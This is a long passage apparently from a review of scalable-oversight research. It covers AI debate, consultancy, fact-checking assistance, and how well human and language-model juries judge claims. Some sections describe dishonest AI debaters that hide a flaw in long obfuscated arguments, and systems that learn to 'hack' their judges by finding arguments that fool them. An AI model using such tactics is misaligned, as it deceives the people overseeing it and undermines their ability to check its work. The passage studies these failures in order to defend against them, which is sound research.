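Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people talking to a model did better than the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants sent on average 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the original gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That is plausible, but people may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped.

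### Showing evidence without a verdict

The information an assistant leaves out can matter as much as the information it shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers tested nine ways of showing parts of this output and a condition without assistance. Each condition had about 72 participants, who could also do their own research. The reference answers were majority verdicts from three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

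The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest. It was right on only 60.5% of them, so accepting its verdicts was a poor strategy.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
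| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other published figures. Seeing search results and quotations made people more accurate when the AI's verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict improved accuracy further when the verdict was right, but greatly reduced it when the verdict was wrong. People who saw only the evidence still had to reach their own conclusion, and the evidence could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

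The difference would also affect a panel. Suppose five people vote on each sentence that the AI has judged wrongly, all the sentences are equally difficult, and people's errors are independent. If each person is right 64% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time. Showing people a persuasive wrong verdict can therefore make a panel less accurate than a single judge.

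The researchers also tried a form of debate, in which people saw two full AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of unassisted people. People didn't rely on the AI too much, but they also didn't benefit from it when it was right. The researchers point out that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and that people had to read twice as much text as in the next longest condition. Some may have ignored it.

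The benefit of evidence disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, with participants from the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing which information helps as judges improve, because a choice based on a single trial with new judges could later do harm.

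### Flaws that nobody can point to

All these remedies assume that someone can find the flaw in a false argument and show it to the judge. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes, 2020) describes a case where this assumption fails. A dishonest debater presents a long argument whose conclusion the honest debater knows to be false. At least one step must be wrong, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Unlike the evidence that consultants kept from their judges, the flawed step is in full view, but even the dishonest debater may be unable to identify it.

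Suppose an argument has 50 steps, one of them is wrong, and they all look equally plausible. If the honest debater challenges one at random, there is a 98% chance that the step is valid and the judge sees nothing wrong with it. The honest debater can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a valid 50-step argument. A rebuttal in the form of a claim doesn't solve this, since the honest debater has no specific objection to make.

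In a larger tree, more steps could contain such a flaw. An advantage of factored evaluation over debate is that judges assess every step, so they do not need a debater to pick out the flawed one. But they still have to recognise the flaw, and a lay judge is unlikely to spot a mistake that an expert cannot find. With more steps, judges are also more likely to reject a valid one, which is especially damaging under the weakest-link rule. Later debate protocols restrict sensitive arguments partly in response to obfuscation, because one hidden mistake can overturn such an argument.

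Judges can also reach the right verdict without finding the flaw. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which participants were right although the model had originally been wrong. In 20, the model supported the correct answer this time. In another 12, participants entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer, consulted an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, they drew contradictory information from the model or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Counting all 72 as successful oversight would overstate how often people detected a problem.

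Experimenters can check this directly if they know where the error is. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a collection of long solutions in which experts have marked the mistakes, so researchers can check both whether a judge rejected a solution and whether the judge identified its flaw. Suppose a judge rejects 90 of 100 flawed solutions but identifies the flaw in only 50. The other 40 rejections rest on something else, such as a general suspicion or a critic's false objection. The same suspicion or objection might also lead the judge to reject sound solutions, so experimenters need to test those too. Rewarding critics for every correct rejection may train them to make convincing accusations instead of finding mistakes.

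## More judges, and more varied ones

A simple response to unreliable judges is to give each step to more of them and count the votes, since one judge may notice a flaw that another overlooks. Whether this works depends on how accurate the judges are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785. A group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. Their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority in any odd-sized group of three or more is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 25 is right 85% of the time.

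By the same calculation, adding judges makes the majority less accurate when p is below 50%. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 25 judges is right only 15% of the time. p was probably below 50% for Ought's claim about the high-school activists, since the quotations made it look true. A developer without an answer key can't tell which other claims have a p below 50%.

The judges need not be equally accurate. In a large group with independent errors, an average accuracy above 50% is enough for the majority to be likely right. Independence is harder to get, because judges in an oversight experiment read the same quotations and arguments, and a misleading one tends to mislead several of them at once.

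### How many judges a panel is worth

There is a standard formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra judges, and *SLMJury* (2026), an evaluation of small language models as judges, applies it to panels. Let v be the variance of one judge's errors and ρ the average correlation between two judges' errors on the same claim. The variance of the average of k judges is

v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

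If the errors were independent, it would be v / k. A panel of k correlated judges is therefore only as precise as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, 25 judges count as 25 / 3.4, or about seven, and 100 judges count as about nine. No number of judges counts as more than 1/ρ, which is ten. (This ρ compares different judges on one claim, whereas the correlation in the earlier sample-size calculations compared one judge's verdicts on different claims.)

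The table shows how adding judges affects the accuracy of a majority vote when each judge is right two thirds of the time. The right-hand column covers the case where claims vary in difficulty and most judges get the hardest ones wrong.

| Judges | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, errors correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 72% |
| 7 | 83% | 77% |
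| 25 | 96% | 82% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 85% |

Twenty-five correlated judges do about as well as seven independent ones, as the formula predicts. Even an unlimited number of correlated judges would be right only 86% of the time, because most judges are wrong about the other 14% of claims. The first six extra judges add ten percentage points to accuracy and the next 18 add five, so a developer with a fixed budget would soon gain more by spending the money on something else.

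### Why a better panel may disagree more

One use for that money is to find judges who make different mistakes, which lowers ρ but also makes them disagree more often. Suppose again that each judge is right two thirds of the time, and that errors correlate at 0.4 in a panel of seven similar judges and at 0.1 in a panel of seven more varied ones. Two judges agree on 73% of claims in the similar panel and on only 60% in the varied one. Yet the majority is right 70% of the time in the similar panel and 77% in the varied one, so a team that chose judges for their agreement would pick the worse panel.

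Adding variety can make a panel less accurate if it means hiring weaker judges. If members of the varied panel were right only 60% of the time, its majority would be right 67% of the time, slightly less often than the similar panel's majority.

The judges also have to differ in ways that lead them to make different errors. Judges of different ages and from different regions may all read "kids" literally. A team can check this on claims with known answers by seeing whether judges who differ in some respect also get different claims wrong. The team can't infer ρ from agreement alone, because accurate judges also agree with one another.

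### The case for juries in debate

An AI system that learns from human verdicts may discover which bad arguments its judge accepts. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) discuss this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the three researchers show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve an error that most jurors share, however large the jury.

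Suppose a dishonest argument has a 30% chance of fooling each judge. If the judges' weaknesses are unrelated, it fools a majority of seven 13% of the time. If all seven have the same weaknesses, it fools a majority 30% of the time, as often as it would fool a single judge.

The protection is weaker against a system that can try many arguments. If 20 arguments each have an independent 13% chance of fooling the jury, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. Training gives a system many opportunities to find such arguments, so a jury's accuracy on typical arguments may be a poor guide to how well it judges a debater that has practised against it. Carro and colleagues concede that their experiments, in which the debaters argued for fixed statements, measure only the typical case.

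### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking offers some evidence on politically mixed crowds. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) studied 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk rated articles from the headline and opening sentences alone. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. This comparison slightly favours the crowd, because an average of three ratings varies less than a single rating and is easier to match.

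A second study from the same year, *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. Ordinary people and professionals assessed 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple voting rules nor machine learning models that used the crowd's ratings did as well as professional fact-checkers. Both approaches worked best with ratings only from people who knew a lot about politics, rather than from a representative crowd.

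Neither crowd faced an AI system trained to persuade it. The studies are therefore better evidence of how far lay people's errors cancel out on ordinary material than of how well a jury would judge a debate.

### Judges who start from opposing beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges for their beliefs, selecting 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. A judge gave a verdict on a claim, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then gave a second verdict. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. The table shows the share of correct verdicts across 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

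| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The two groups started with similar accuracy, even though they disagreed about the pandemic in general. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones. People can't work out whether that is true just from believing that masks work.

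Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy was most harmful when the consultant argued against a judge who was already right. In those cases, mainstream judges kept the correct answer only 39.5% of the time, and sceptics 60.9%. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, but only the first difference was statistically significant. A test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so the experiment does not establish that debate helps one group more than the other.

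A later version of the paper by Rahman and colleagues adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

These results are for individual judges, not mixed panels. They suggest that including sceptics would hardly lower a panel's average accuracy after a debate. A mixed panel can beat a uniform one only if sceptics and mainstream judges get different claims wrong, and group averages do not show whether they did.

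### Five experiments and 72 artificial juries

Carro and colleagues tested both individuals and groups. They recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept 507 after exclusions. The claims covered ten scientific and technological developments. For each, participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. About half the participants began with the wrong general belief.

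The table gives the share of correct answers on the specific statements. The p-values compare the first two columns and allow for the number of tests.

| Protocol | Sample | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judge | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 1.0 |
| Debate, single judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | 0.028 |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – | 0.028 |
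| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – | 0.028 |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 0.118 |
| Debate, then discussion with two language models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 1.0 |

In the remaining experiment, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Before reading the debate, they had been right about the original claim 50.6% of the time.

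The gain for single judges is less certain than its p-value suggests. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. The final figures, 57.6% and 48.8%, are close enough that chance could explain the difference.

Carro and colleagues formed the juries after the experiments. They put 216 people who had seen debates into groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% therefore measures how much debate improved the groups' votes. Measuring what voting added requires comparing the groups with individuals who had also read a debate.

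Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, 324 people were right 59% of the time after reading a debate. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy will be right 63% of the time, almost exactly the 62.5% that the groups achieved. We would expect this if the judges mostly made different mistakes. But with only 72 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 74%, so voting may have added nothing.

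The members' starting beliefs made a much larger difference. After the debate, the 36 groups in which most members began with the correct general belief voted correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the 36 groups in which most began with the wrong belief.

### Voting, weighting and discussion

A plain vote counts all judges equally, however confident they are. Carro and colleagues' confidence-weighted vote gave more confident judges more influence and got 47 of the 72 groups right, compared with 45 for the plain vote. A difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting is better.

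There is some reason to expect that weighting judges' answers by their confidence would help. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 74.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Weighting will do harm on questions that mislead most people, because the majority is often confident in the wrong answer on those questions. AISI's open research questions include giving less weight to a rater's less confident choices and to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

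Judges can also be weighted by their records on claims with known answers. If their errors are independent, the best rule multiplies the odds that each judge on a side is right, then picks the side with the higher product. A judge with a record of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and one with a record of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1. If three 60% judges disagree with one 80% judge, their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, so the rule picks the 80% judge's answer. The weights are only as reliable as the records, which may come from short tests on claims easier than those that need oversight.

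Unlike voting, discussion lets a judge who has spotted a flaw tell the others about it, but it can also spread one judge's mistake to the whole panel. In Carro and colleagues' human groups, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1, so the increase was not a sign of greater accuracy.

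Carro et al. and AISI both cite an experiment by Navajas et al. (2018) in which brief small-group discussions did improve collective accuracy. Much of the research on crowds concerns numerical estimates, where one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. A group deciding between true and false has no middle value to settle on, which may be one reason the results differ.

If a team does let judges talk, it should record their independent verdicts first. Five judges may agree after a discussion only because one of them persuaded the rest, and the earlier verdicts would show this.

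### Panels of language models

A large panel of language models is a much cheaper alternative to human judges, but in *SLMJury*, the best jury of three models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. The ten juries were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The top models shared most of their mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same on several datasets. None of its juries was significantly more accurate than the best individual judge on any of them. In 82 of 83 cases where one judge, a model called Jev, had made an error with high confidence, a jury of three stronger language models gave the same wrong answer.

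These comparisons slightly understate the value of juries, because the researchers identified the best single judge by checking the answers. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model to pick, so a jury that matches the best one would still be useful, although it would not catch errors that the models share.

A 2026 conference paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, tested polling on several question-answering and forecasting tasks. Asking many models, or one model many times, usually did not make the answers more truthful, and the models often agreed when they were wrong. The paper suggests using disagreement as a warning that a question needs further checks, but not treating agreement as proof that an answer is true.

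*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes the contrary case for reasoning problems, arguing that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct answers better than a model trained to score reasoning steps, provided the models make different errors. The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. Suppose two of five models correctly answer 42 to a mathematics problem, and the other three make unrelated mistakes. Those three will probably give three different numbers, so 42 wins with two votes. On a true-or-false question, which is the kind oversight protocols usually end with, the three mistaken models all give the same answer and outvote the other two.

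Carro and colleagues also ran juries of three and seven models. They prompted some models to hold the correct general belief and others the wrong one, with majorities of two to one or four to three. When every juror was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, none of the voting rules improved significantly on the jurors' verdicts before the debate, and seven jurors did no better than three.

Requiring the jurors to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. This drop may exaggerate the harm, because Carro and colleagues scored the 4.1% of juries that never agreed as if they had answered incorrectly.

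When copies of the same model discussed their answers in juries of three, jurors in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those in a wrong minority corrected theirs 17.7% of the time. In juries of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it is only weak evidence that wrong answers are more persuasive in such groups.

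In mixed juries, whose members came from five models and had different demographic profiles, the pattern reversed. In three-member juries, correct minorities gave way 18.7% of the time and incorrect ones 25.8%. In seven-member juries, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and here the effect of diversity was significant. Discussion raised the accuracy of these seven-member juries from 58.3% to 64.3%, the only significant gain from discussion in any of the model juries. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the demographic profiles together, so they can't tell which helped. They also did not test voting in mixed juries.

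The analysis covered only models, so it doesn't show that correct human minorities give way more easily. Human and model jurors also differed in how reliable their confidence was. Models with the wrong general belief were less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly. Weighting votes by confidence still raised final accuracy, from 53.8% to 55.3% with three jurors and from 56.3% to 62.1% with seven. The gain came from juries in which most members had the wrong belief. With seven jurors, weighting raised accuracy in those juries from 20.7% to 42.9% but lowered it in the others from 91.9% to 81.3%.

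Combining people with models has produced mixed results too. Carro and colleagues cite work by Abels and Lenaerts (2025) in which mixed groups of people and models outperformed groups of either alone. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, people who discussed a debate with two models improved by less than three points, which was not significant.

### Averaging belief instead of knowledge

Even when a panel is balanced between two camps, its verdict can reflect only who was invited. Suppose 85% of one camp and 25% of the other would judge a particular claim correctly. In a large panel with equal numbers from each, the right answer gets 55% of the votes and wins. If the second camp supplies 60% of the judges, the right answer gets 49% and loses, even though the evidence is the same.

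Carro and colleagues' human groups came close to this. In their single-judge debate experiment, people with the correct general belief were right about the specific claim 61.7% of the time before the debate, compared with 20.0% for people with the wrong one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed would find it hard to accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. A vote before the debate would mostly have reflected how many people held each general belief.

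The objection is weaker for Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate from the start. After a debate, each group's confidence also moved about 15 points towards the truth. Averaging across the groups can't explain a shift within each one, so the judges must have learned something from the arguments.

A balanced panel's verdict depends more on its members' beliefs when the claim follows closely from the belief that divides them. Breaking an argument into small steps may help, since judges usually disagree less about whether a quotation supports a sentence than about the conclusion. An experimenter can test this by giving judges from both camps the same steps and comparing their accuracy on claims that favour each side. If each camp is accurate only when the correct answer favours its side, the panel is averaging its members' beliefs.

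Some disagreements are about values, and for those a developer may want a fair average of views. Voudouris and colleagues list biased judgment and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. A balanced panel may be a reasonable way to handle contested values but still do little about biased judgment.

For factual claims, a developer could accept a step only if a majority of each camp accepts it. A false claim that appeals to one camp would then usually fail, but the true claim in the example would also fail, because only 25% of the second camp would accept it. A developer who cares mainly about precision might tolerate rejecting one true step, but under the weakest-link rule, that would be enough to reject a true argument.
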